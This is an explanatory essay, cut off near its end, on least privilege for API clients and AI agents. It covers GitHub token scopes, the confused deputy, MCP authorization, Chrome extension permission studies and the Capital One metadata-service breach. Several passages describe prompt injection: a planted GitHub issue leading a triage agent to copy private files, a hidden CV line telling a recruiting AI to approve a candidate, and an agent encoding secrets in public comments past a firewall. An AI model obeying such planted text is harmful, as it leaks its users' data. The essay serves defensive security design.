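# Least privilege for API clients and AI agents: what limiting a client's permissions protects, and what it does not

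## What a client is allowed to do, and how limits on it work

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage that can result from a bug in a program or an intruder posing as a legitimate user. For example, a program that can write to only one file cannot damage any others, whatever the cause.

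Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs on a shared computer. Much software now calls other organizations' computers over the internet, and the rule also applies there, with a few new terms. A *client* is a program, integration or AI agent that calls a service. The *upstream service* receives the calls and holds the data or carries out the action. Sometimes a third party, called an *intermediary*, keeps a customer's credentials and calls the service for them.

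Suppose a software team keeps forty repositories on GitHub, a hosting service for code. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and people report bugs in the project by opening "issues" there. The team sets up an AI agent to triage one repository's issues by reading each new one, adding a label and sometimes posting a reply. The agent is the client and GitHub is the upstream service. If the team rents the agent from a company that stores the team's credential, that company is an intermediary. The credential works on all forty repositories, so the agent's *reach*, meaning everything that whoever controls the agent can read, change or delete, is about forty times what the job requires. This makes the agent *overprivileged*.

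### Tokens and scopes

The credential in such a setup is usually an access token, a string that the client sends with each call to prove what it may do. Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use, so a copied token works as well as the original.

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person authorize an application to act at a service without sharing their password. The application requests certain kinds of access, the person approves them, and an authorization server issues a token. These kinds of access are called scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* describes as "named groups of permissions". A scope can limit a token's access but cannot add to the permissions the person already has, so a token with an administrator's scope gives no administrative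 power if the person who approved it is not an administrator.

A client's permissions can be limited only as finely as the service's scopes allow. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the scope named "repo" covers reading and writing code, managing collaborators and setting up webhooks (automatic messages to an outside address), in both public and private repositories. The same list has narrower scopes for commit statuses, deployment statuses and invitations, but none for issues alone. An OAuth application that only needs to label issues in one private repository must therefore request the right to rewrite code in every repository its user can write to. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, but this offers limited protection because an intruder with the "repo" scope can still overwrite the code.

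Developers can also create tokens by hand for their own scripts. The older kind, which GitHub now calls "classic", uses the same broad scopes. When GitHub (2022) introduced a fine-grained alternative, it described classic tokens as reaching every repository and organization the user could access, with no compulsory expiry date. With a fine-grained token, the team in the example can select the one repository, grant permission to read and write issues, and set the token to lapse after thirty days. (It will still be able to read every public repository on GitHub, as all such tokens can.)

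Teams sometimes use broad tokens out of necessity as well as carelessness. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists jobs that fine-grained tokens cannot yet do, including working across several organizations at once and contributing to a repository as an outside collaborator. A developer who needs to do one of these jobs goes back to a classic token, which can reach everything the account can.

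### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish two ways for a computer to record who may do what. An access control list belongs to an object, such as a file, and names everyone authorized to use it. The system checks the caller's identity against this list. A capability is an unforgeable ticket, held by a user or program, that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object, so the system only has to check the ticket.

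The choice matters when one program acts for two parties. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX.

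Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One customer named (SYSX)BILL, the file that held Tymshare's billing records. The customer was not allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's license and opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides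 files needed protection. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it ran on authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy*, from the University of Texas, call this an excess of "ambient authority": permission that a program exercises just by running, without specifying which permission it is using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which works like a ticket. The compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer hands over a second ticket, instead of a file name, for the file that is to receive the debugging output. A customer without a ticket for the billing file therefore cannot have the compiler write the output there.

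Least privilege would have been a simpler but partial fix, because it limits the damage a confused program can do without correcting the confusion. The compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, (SYSX)STAT, but had permission to write to all of them. If its permission had covered only that file, it could not have written to the billing records. A customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the place for debugging output and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that this file needs protection too.

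A bearer token doesn't fit neatly into either scheme. It is a kind of ticket, since possession is enough. But the token in the example covers forty repositories, and the client picks one by naming it in each call. The name is separate from the authority, as it was at Tymshare, so anyone who can influence the name can influence which of the forty repositories the token is used on.

### Agents that take their instructions from text

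AI agents have made this an everyday problem, partly because connecting them to services has become easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connections developers had been writing for every new data source. A developer wraps a data source or tool in an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect to it. An MCP server for GitHub would offer the triage agent actions such as listing issues or adding a label.

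Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes permission checks optional, but prescribes a version of OAuth for servers that make them over the web. A client that calls without a token receives a refusal, which should list the scopes it needs, such as one for reading files. If the client later tries to write a file, a second refusal lists the writing scope, and the client asks for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. The client starts with few scopes, as least privilege recommends, but by default it gains scopes over a long job without losing any. The Agentic AI Foundation, commenting on this revision, notes that agents' tasks may run for long periods and require more privileges along the way. If the first refusal lists no scopes, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list, so a server that publishes a long list will get overprivileged clients.

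The standard is stricter about where a token works. The client must specify which MCP server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other, so a token stolen from one server does not work on another. The rule does not limit the separate credential that an MCP server may itself hold for GitHub, whose permissions can be as broad as its owner chose.

Prompt injection means placing text where an AI agent will read it and take it for instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so a stranger can write text that the triage agent will read. The stranger could ask the agent to copy files from the team's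 private repositories into its reply. If the agent complies, GitHub receives ordinary calls with a valid token. Security researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2025 on agents connected to GitHub and to the database service Supabase.

The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this attack completely by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. On this view, developers should plan for the worst that an attacker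 could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used the customer's ticket for debugging output and the compiler's own ticket for statistics. In an agent, the model chooses which tool to use on which repository, and the attacker's text can influence that choice. Limiting the agent to one ticket would therefore help much more than giving it forty separate ones.

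David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Few useful agents can follow this rule fully. A stranger can open an issue on a public repository and comment on it but cannot label it, so even the modest triage agent, which can label issues, has a permission that strangers writing to it lack.

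### What a rule can limit

A permission is a rule that something outside the client enforces. A sentence in the agent's prompt telling it to stay out of the other thirty-nine repositories is not a permission, because the agent may disregard it after reading a planted issue. Permissions can limit the operation (adding a label, but not pushing code), the data (one repository), the arguments of a call, how long and from where a credential works, and the network addresses that the client can contact.

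Scopes mostly limit operations and data. Limits on arguments, the values inside a call, usually need extra mechanisms. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes some of these for Agentic Workflows, a GitHub system that runs AI agents as part of a repository's automation. The designers assumed that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, so they gave it a read-only connection to the repository and had it write its proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary fixed programs discard kinds of change that the workflow's author did not allow, cap the number of changes (for example, three pull requests, or proposed code changes, per run) and remove unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission then makes the remaining changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a version in which the agent requests a new issue and the separate job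 creates it. Researchers working on IFTTT, a service that connects other services by simple rules, took a different approach and limited each token to a single rule.

Time limits on tokens protect less than they seem to. A token that expires after thirty days is useless to a thief who finds it in an old backup, but an attack on a working agent needs only minutes. Many clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, so a thief who steals both can keep getting in after the first access token expires.

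A service can limit where a token can be used by accepting it only from listed network addresses or by tying it to a secret key. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett et al., 2023) standardizes the second method, in which the client proves with each call that it holds a private key matching the token. Someone who copies the token without the key cannot use it. The method does not prevent prompt injection, since an agent following injected instructions still has its own key.

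Limits on network destinations restrict where an agent can send data. GitHub runs its agents in a sealed container behind a firewall, and a trusted program outside the container holds the keys for the outside tools. An agent that cannot contact an attacker's website cannot send a password there. It may still be allowed to post publicly, however, and GitHub warns that a deceived agent could encode secrets in an issue or a comment. The firewall therefore does little to keep secrets in without the check on what the agent writes, and neither would stop a planted issue from getting the triage agent to apply the wrong label. Coding agents also need compilers, scripts and much else from the machine they run on, and GitHub describes keeping every secret away from them as a trade-off between security and usefulness.

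### Three failures and the losses they cause

Three things can go wrong for the team with the triage agent, and limiting the agent's permissions helps more with some than with others.

The client itself can fail by misusing a token it legitimately holds, either because a planted GitHub issue deceives the agent or because the agent makes a mistake. In both cases, nobody has stolen the token and GitHub is working as designed.

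An attacker can break into the intermediary and steal the tokens it holds. If the team rents its agent, the company that runs it stores the team's token, probably with those of many other customers. The attacker can then call GitHub directly with the stolen token, so the agent's resistance to bad instructions offers no protection.

The upstream service can also be faulty. GitHub might carry out an operation it should have refused, or show one customer another's private code. GitHub is a *multi-tenant* service, meaning that it keeps many customers' data on shared infrastructure. The checks that stop one customer from accessing another's data are called *tenant isolation*. When those checks fail, the attacker may be another customer using their own valid token.

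A rough formula for the team's expected loss in a year has one term for each failure, the probability (p) that it happens times the damage (D) that is then within reach:

`L = p_client × D_client + p_intermediary × D_intermediary + p_upstream × D_upstream`

The formula counts the same data twice if two failures destroy it in one year, but this makes little difference when the probabilities are small. The formula matches David C's advice that organizations can only hope to reduce the likelihood or impact of prompt injection. Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers p_client, and removing permissions lowers D_client.

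The figures in this example are invented to show a pattern. In any year, the agent has a 5 percent chance of going badly wrong, the intermediary has a 2 percent chance of a break-in, and the upstream service has a 1 percent chance of a fault that exposes the team's data. Losing control of one repository costs $10,000, so losing control of all forty costs $400,000. A token that covers only the issues in one repository puts $2,000 at risk. Repairing the upstream service cuts the chance of a fault from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

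| Invented example | Client fails | Break-in at intermediary | Upstream fault | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for forty repositories | $20,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $32,000 |
| Token for issues in one repository | $100 | $40 | $4,000 | $4,140 |
| Token for forty, service repaired | $20,000 | $8,000 | $400 | $28,400 |
| Token for issues in one, service repaired | $100 | $40 | $400 | $540 |

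The narrower token nearly eliminates the first two losses but does not change the upstream one, which only the repair reduces. The repair has no effect on the first two. Once the team has narrowed its token, almost all the remaining risk is in a service the team does not control.

The upstream column, however, rests on the assumption that the fault lets an attacker bypass the team's token entirely, as a failure of tenant isolation would. Other faults can be exploited only by passing a permission check that still works. Suppose the fault is in an operation on code, and an attacker can reach the team's data only by calling that operation with the team's own token. A token limited to issues cannot make that call. If the most damage the attacker can then do with it is the same $2,000, the upstream term drops from $4,000 to $20 and the total from $4,140 to $160, without any repair. If the permission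 check itself is broken, so that any valid token gives access to everything, the narrow token protects no better than the wide one and the upstream term stays at $4,000. To estimate how much a narrow token helps against a real fault, one therefore has to know whether the attack depended on the customer's permissions or bypassed them.

The formula omits the drawbacks of narrowing permissions, such as tasks that fail because a permission is missing or hours spent approving requests. It also treats probability and damage as independent, although an intermediary that holds powerful tokens is presumably a more attractive target than one that holds weak ones. Nor does it show that some upstream changes lower more than one term. For example, a service that keeps deleted data recoverable for a month reduces the damage from a deceived agent as well as from its own faults.

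It also describes only one customer. If a thousand teams with the same invented figures use the same service, the repair saves each team $3,600 a year, whether or not it has looked at its tokens, for a total of $3.6 million a year. A team that narrows its own token saves $27,860 but saves the other 999 teams nothing.

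## Chrome extensions: did permission limits contain real vulnerabilities?

A browser extension is a program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or dictionary lookup. It is a client of the browser because it calls the browser to read web pages, bookmarks or the browsing history. Most extension developers are not security experts, and a bug in an extension can let a malicious web page take it over and make the same calls.

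### From full power to declared permissions

In 2010, Firefox extensions ran with all of the user's own privileges. A web page that exploited a bug in an extension could read and write any file on the computer and start other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88 percent did not need all of these privileges. However, 76 percent used more powerful interfaces than they needed, which made their privileges hard to reduce.

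The same paper proposed a three-part design, which Google adopted for Chrome. The developer declares the extension's permissions in a file called the manifest, and the browser blocks protected calls that the manifest does not cover. Some permissions apply to a kind of data, such as bookmarks, and others apply to websites.

The design also separates the extension into components. Content scripts run inside web pages with almost no privileges, while a core holds the permissions, runs outside the pages, and communicates with the content scripts by messages. Finally, the browser isolates content scripts from the page's own scripts. Boodman (2010) explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* that both kinds of script can change the page and see each other's changes, but they cannot exchange references to objects in their programs, so privileges do not accidentally leak between them.

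### How far an attacker could get

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested this design on 100 Chrome extensions in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*. They chose the 50 most popular extensions and 50 at random in June 2011. They reviewed each one by hand, feeding it malicious data and checking its source code for ways that outside data could run as code. They then built attacks to confirm the flaws. They looked only for mistakes by honest developers, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. Popular extensions did no better than the others, accounting for 22 of the 40.

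In 27 extensions the flaw was in the core, so an attacker who exploited it would gain every permission the extension had. For example, Google's dictionary extension fetched definitions over an unencrypted connection and inserted them into one of its privileged pages as HTML, which can contain scripts. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the user could replace a definition with a script, which would run with the extension's permissions.

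Carlini and colleagues graded each of the 27 by the worst that an attacker could do with those permissions.

| Worst severity | What the attacker gains | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No permissions | 4 (15%) |
| Low | Access to websites without sensitive data, or ways to annoy the user | 3 (11%) |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or specific websites with important personal data | 8 (30%) |
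| High | The contents of every website | 12 (44%) |
| Critical | The ability to run any program on the user's computer | 0 |

They reasoned that all 27 would have been critical without a permission system. Because 15 of the extensions were graded below "high", they concluded that permissions significantly reduced the severity of about half the flaws.

How well permissions contained the flaws depends on which severity grades count as containment. Medium severity can still be serious, because 19 of the 27 extensions had a permission that would let an attacker collect the user's browsing history or redirect pages. If only "none" and "low" count, permissions contained the flaw in seven extensions. Still, even the twelve worst cases gave an attacker less than a flawed Firefox extension did, which was control over the whole computer. No case was critical, partly because the researchers replaced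 four extensions in the sample that included native programs, which Chrome's permissions do not restrict. The grades describe what an attacker could have reached, not losses that users suffered.

### What a change to the browser added

Permissions limited the damage from these flaws but did not prevent them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that two bans on unsafe coding practices would prevent 47 of the 50 vulnerabilities in extension cores. Extensions could no longer load scripts over unencrypted connections or run scripts embedded in a page's HTML, so a tampered dictionary definition would appear as inert text. About 80 percent of the 100 extensions would need changes to comply, but none would permanently lose a feature.

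Google made a slightly stricter set of bans mandatory, starting with Chrome 18. Carlini and colleagues expected the new policy to remove every core vulnerability they had found and to permanently break two extensions. The policy did not cover the flaws that some extensions created in otherwise secure websites by inserting unencrypted scripts.

In the formula for expected loss, permissions lowered D_client, the damage when a client fails, and the bans lowered p_client, the chance that it fails. The bans reduced the risk from these flaws far more, and they did not rely on each developer to act. Carlini and colleagues had contacted 32 developers of vulnerable extensions, and 19 had fixed their flaws by February 2012. Some extensions had new flaws by then. Permissions were still useful as a second defense, since they limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found or thought to ban.

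### Requests for more than the program needs

A permission system gives little protection if developers ask for everything. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some extensions request unnecessary permissions, and *Verified Security for Browser Extensions*, by Guha, Fredrikson and Livshits, also reports that this is common. Carlini and colleagues did not count how often unnecessary permissions made a vulnerability worse. Twelve flawed extensions could read every website, but the study does not establish how many needed to. The 27 extensions with core flaws requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought careless programmers would also be careless about permissions.

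They counted how often developers weakened the separation between components. Among 61 extensions whose content scripts had no flaw of this kind, 23 (38 percent) had a core that would let an attacker who took over the content script use some of the core's permissions by sending it messages. In four of them, the attacker would gain every permission. AdBlock's content script, for instance, sent the core the name of a function to run, and the core would also accept the name of a built-in function that runs any text as code. This is Hardy's confused deputy inside a single program. But the 38 percent is hypothetical, because isolation from the page worked so well that attackers could run their own code in only two of the 100 extensions' content scripts.

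The Google Voice extension had a flaw that narrower permissions could not have fixed. The extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links, and placed a call when the user clicked a link and then clicked to confirm. A malicious page could simulate both clicks and place a call from the user's account. Taking away the extension's ability to place calls would have removed the feature.

The direct evidence on excessive permission requests comes from phones. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a tool that compares the permissions an Android application requests with those its API calls require. They ran it on 940 applications and found about one-third overprivileged. Among the overprivileged applications that the tool could analyze fully, 56 percent had only one unnecessary permission and 94 percent had four or fewer.

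Felt and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements of 78 functions, while their own tests found 1,259 functions that required permissions. Developers guessed from similar-sounding names, copied wrong advice from message boards, and forgot to remove permissions they had added for testing. They also requested permissions for work that another program did for them. Of the applications that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81 percent took pictures by opening the phone's own camera application, which already had the permission.

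Some developers may have deliberately requested more permissions than they needed. An Android application stopped receiving automatic updates if its new version needed more permissions, so developers had a reason to request any they might need later at the start. Better documentation would not remove that incentive.

### Extensions since 2012

Google's *Program Policies* require Chrome extension developers to request the narrowest permissions that their features need and forbid them to "future proof" an extension by requesting permissions for features that do not exist yet. Each extension must also have a single, narrow purpose. In *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (July 2026), Walton announced a further rule, enforced from August 1, that any user data an extension collects must be strictly necessary to that purpose. The announcement lists no change to the rule on permissions.

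Many extensions appear to break the permissions rule. *Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 extensions with at least 500,000 users each. About 37 percent requested a permission that their code never used. Fifty could read and change cookies, the small files that often keep a user logged in to a website, and the researchers judged that 39 of those had no good reason to.

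An earlier and much larger survey gave a higher figure. *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues, 2022) classified 59 percent of 136,018 browser extensions, collected in December 2019, as potentially overprivileged. Its method can overcount, because it can miss a call hidden in obscure code and so treat a permission as unused. It can also undercount, because it passes any extension whose only permissions are website addresses, even if they cover every website. Access to every website is what put Carlini and colleagues' twelve worst cases in the "high" category.

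Broad website access is common, and much of it may be necessary. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) reports that 12,576 of 101,414 extensions collected in 2022 could insert scripts into any web page. Silva and colleagues examined 67 such broad settings among the popular extensions they studied and judged only 14 unjustified. An ad blocker, for example, has a narrow purpose but has to work on nearly every page. Least privilege can remove such a blocker's access to cookies or bookmarks while leaving its most dangerous permission, broad website access, in place.

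An unused permission also adds to what an attacker can reach by hijacking the extension. *Passwords and FIDO2* assumes that an attacker who compromises an extension through its supply chain cannot change the manifest, and so is limited to the permissions the extension already has. Those include any unused ones, and Silva and colleagues point out that an update can start using a dormant permission without asking the user again.

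Vulnerabilities have persisted too. *On the Security and Privacy Risks of Browser Extensions* (Fass, 2026), a keynote given in June 2026, described an automated search of 155,000 Chrome extensions from 2021 that found 184 vulnerable ones, with about three million users in total. In one, any web page could send a message to the content script, which forwarded it to the core, which ran it as code. The rate is far below the 40 in 100 that Carlini and colleagues found, but this does not show a corresponding improvement, because they reviewed extensions by hand and included attacks over the network, while the later tool searched for dangerous paths from web pages and other extensions.

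Fass also reports that malware was a bigger problem than buggy extensions. Of some 346 million users who installed dangerous extensions between 2020 and 2023, about 280 million installed ones that contained malware. A malicious developer will request whatever permissions the attack needs, so permission limits protect users much less against such a developer unless the user or the store refuses the request.

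### From fixed programs to clients whose tasks vary

An extension's developer writes both the code and the permission list before anyone installs it. Even so, Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues note that finding exactly which permissions a program's functions require is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. Tools like theirs search the code for calls instead, which is a workable substitute when the code is fixed.

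This substitute is much weaker for an AI agent, because the agent's calls depend on what its user requests and what it reads along the way. Suppose the team from the earlier example asks its agent to label issues on Monday and repair a bug on Tuesday. A single permission list that covers both jobs lets the agent rewrite code on Monday, when a planted issue may deceive it. Under Google's rules, this would count as future proofing in an extension, and the developer would probably have to make two extensions. But people use a general-purpose agent because it can do many kinds of work. Tokens at online services can also grant more permissions than needed even when the task is fixed, as the IFTTT researchers found.

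The basic mechanism of containment carries over to AI agents. Carlini and colleagues based their grades on the assumption that the attacker already controls the core, however the attacker gained control. A deceived agent that can only label issues cannot push code, just as a compromised extension without the bookmarks permission cannot read bookmarks.

These numbers do not carry over to AI agents. Fifteen of the 27 extensions were rated below "high" because their developers in 2011 had not asked for access to every website. An agent with access to all of its owner's accounts would resemble the other twelve. The success of the coding bans is an even poorer guide, because they worked by preventing data from running as code, and a language model has no reliable way to separate data from instructions. Agents therefore have to rely on permissions more than extensions did, since permissions were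 only a second defense for extensions, whose main flaws Chrome could ban.

Chrome offers one model for limiting a client whose needs change. According to Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues, users can restrict an extension to the current site or to the moments when they click it, instead of letting it run on all sites. A dictionary extension restricted this way can still work on any page without having access to all of them at once. An agent could similarly get new permissions for each task, but a person or program would have to predict what the task will need. If the prediction is too narrow, the task fails, and if it is too broad, the permissions protect less, so experiments on agents have to measure both task completion and protection.

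## Capital One, 2019: a narrower role or a safer metadata service

Google controlled the browser that every Chrome extension ran in, so it could ban unsafe code for all developers at once. In cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage from a provider, the customer chooses what each of its programs may do, but the provider designs the service that issues credentials to those programs. In 2019 an intruder exploited weaknesses in both the permissions and the credential service at Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

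### The theft

Paige Thompson wrote a program in late March 2019 that searched for cloud customers with a particular firewall mistake, according to the indictment described in WIRED's *Everything We Know About the Capital One Hacking Case So Far*. Thompson had once worked for AWS, but that job gave her no inside access. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025) recounts that she scanned millions of internet addresses, obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and copied data from at least 30. She also used stolen credentials to start servers at the victims' expense and mine cryptocurrency on them.

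Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's tip on July 17 and confirmed it two days later, according to BigDATAwire's *Capital One hack highlights poor data security practices* (2019), which cites a Justice Department release. The bank announced on July 29 that the theft affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2019). The intruder had taken 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers, but no card numbers or passwords.

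The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the public cloud and for being slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). The bank also agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action by customers (Smith-Craig, *Capital One settles for USD 190 million following data breach*). A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer fraud in 2022. The trial judge ordered more than $40 million in restitution and sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served, plus five years of probation. In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit found that sentence unreasonably light and sent the case back for resentencing.

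### How the firewall gave away its credentials

A program on a rented server often has to use other cloud services, such as storage. Keeping a permanent password on the server would be risky, so AWS lets the customer attach a *role*, a named set of permissions, to the server. Programs there can then get temporary credentials for the role from the *instance metadata service*, at a fixed address that only software on that server can contact. In 2019, the service would return the credentials in response to a single ordinary web request from the server, without further checking whether the sender was entitled to them.

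Capital One's server ran a web application firewall, a program that receives a website's incoming requests, blocks suspicious ones and forwards the rest. Krebs on Security (2019) explains that a configuration mistake let Thompson make the firewall relay requests to the metadata service. She could not contact that service from outside, but the firewall could, and it passed the reply back to her. An attack that gets a server to send a request on an outsider's behalf is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). The firewall was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own access to send requests to a destination that an outsider had chosen.

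Thompson could then call AWS's storage service directly, because the credentials also worked from other machines. The credentials expired quickly, but this gave little protection, since someone who had obtained one set through the firewall could presumably get another the same way.

These credentials were valuable because the firewall's role could, according to Krebs on Security, list and read the files in any of the bank's storage buckets. Rackspace's *Capital One data breach*, drawing on the criminal complaint, reports that the intruder tried to reach more than 700 buckets. Encryption apparently did not help. Plaintiffs quoted in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* contended that a role's credentials automatically decrypt any data the role may read.

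It is unclear why a firewall had such a role. According to a commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, staff often "borrow" existing roles for new purposes, and large accounts usually contain forgotten servers. The commentary also considers whether someone gave the firewall this access deliberately, but all of this is conjecture.

### The same flaw with a narrower role

If the firewall had been misconfigured in the same way but its role had allowed only what the firewall needed, such as writing its logs to one bucket, Thompson would still have obtained valid credentials. She could have used them to write false log entries, but AWS would have refused her requests to list and read customers' files. A narrower role limits the credentials however an intruder gets them, so it would also have worked against someone who had taken over the firewall completely.

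Her other victims provide some evidence that role permissions mattered. The Ninth Circuit writes that she downloaded stored data "if the credentials permitted", and she took data from at least 30 of the 200 or more organizations whose credentials she had. Narrower roles probably protected some of the rest, but the court does not explain each case, and some may have had nothing she wanted. Limiting access to data also would not have prevented every loss, because a role that could start servers but not read files would still have let her mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

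Narrow roles are also harder to write than they sound. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of a harmless-looking, ready-made AWS policy for buying software in Amazon's marketplace. An attacker with the policy's permissions can start a server, attach a more powerful role to it and so gain control of the whole account. Even a well-written role would not have fixed the firewall, which might still have relayed requests to other internal systems.

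### The same role with a safer metadata service

AWS released a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, in November 2019, less than four months after Capital One's announcement. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how it works. A program must open a session with a PUT request, a type of web request that browsers and websites seldom use. The service replies with a secret token, which the program must include in each later request for credentials.

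An outsider who can only get a firewall to relay ordinary requests cannot open a session, and so gets no credentials. AWS analyzed other companies' firewall products and the ways customers misconfigure them, and found that the vast majority do not let PUT requests through.

IMDSv2 has two further checks, though neither would have helped much at Capital One. It gives no token to a request carrying the X-Forwarded-For header, which many relaying programs add to identify the original sender. But AWS notes that web application firewalls usually leave this header out. By default, the packet carrying the token also expires before it can leave the server. This stops the token from getting out through a server misconfigured as a router, but a firewall that receives the reply itself can send the contents on in a new packet.

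Protection against a misconfigured firewall like Capital One's therefore depends almost entirely on requiring a PUT request. According to a technical commentary at dotat.at, firewalls are meant to forward every type of request, so the same misconfiguration would expose the credentials under either version of the metadata service. But AWS's analysis suggests that most would not forward a PUT request. IMDSv2 would probably have stopped this theft, but that depends on how Capital One's firewall handled PUT requests.

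The new version also doesn't stop an intruder who can run programs on the server, since they can open a session as any legitimate program would. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, collects credentials from the metadata service. Only a narrower role limits what a thief can read with credentials stolen this way. The table compares the two remedies, assuming the old version of the service is off wherever IMDSv2 is in use.

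| Configuration | Firewall relays only ordinary requests | Firewall relays every type of request | Intruder runs programs on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad role, old service | All stored data | All stored data | All stored data |
| Narrow role, old service | What the firewall needs | What the firewall needs | What the firewall needs |
| Broad role, IMDSv2 | Nothing | All stored data | All stored data |
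| Narrow role, IMDSv2 | Nothing | What the firewall needs | What the firewall needs |

The narrow role lowers D_client in the formula for expected loss. IMDSv2 lowers p_client, even though the provider made the change, because it makes customers' own mistakes harder to exploit.

### The argument over responsibility

In October 2019, a few weeks before AWS released IMDSv2, US Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their charge that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable to SSRF. According to CIO Dive, their letter cited a prominent public demonstration of the problem in 2014 and the mandatory protections that Google and Microsoft already had. The senators also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon, along with the company's promise to look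 into it, according to American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach*. They concluded that Amazon bore "some responsibility" for the theft.

Amazon called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians" (SecureWorld) and blamed a misconfigured Capital One firewall. It had already told reporters that AWS "functioned as designed" (AWSInsider, 2019). PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One* quotes a more specific defense, that SSRF was only one of several steps the intruder took after getting in, and that the intruder could have used other methods instead.

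That defense has some merit. If Thompson had found another way to the credentials, a narrower role would still have helped, but a safer metadata service would not. But the senators were criticizing the design itself, so saying that the service worked as designed does not answer them. The other victims strengthen their case. At least 200 organizations lost credentials to one person, which suggests that their mistakes were common enough for a provider to plan for. A narrower role at Capital One could have protected only Capital One. If AWS had required something like IMDSv2 from every customer before March 2019, Thompson's scan would probably have failed at many of these organizations, even if they had never noticed their mistakes.

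### How long the repair took to reach customers

When AWS released IMDSv2, it left both versions on by default. It called the old one "fully secure" and said that some customers had tools that still used it. An intruder can use the old version wherever it is available, so customers gained the full protection only by turning the old version off. If AWS had released IMDSv2 the same way a year earlier, Capital One would still have been exposed until someone at the bank changed the setting.

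Few customers enforced IMDSv2 quickly. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, measures how many of its customers' AWS servers accept only IMDSv2. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight* reports that 93 percent of servers did not enforce it in September 2022, almost three years after its release. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* covers the next two years, and Tafani-Dereeper gives the figure for 2025.

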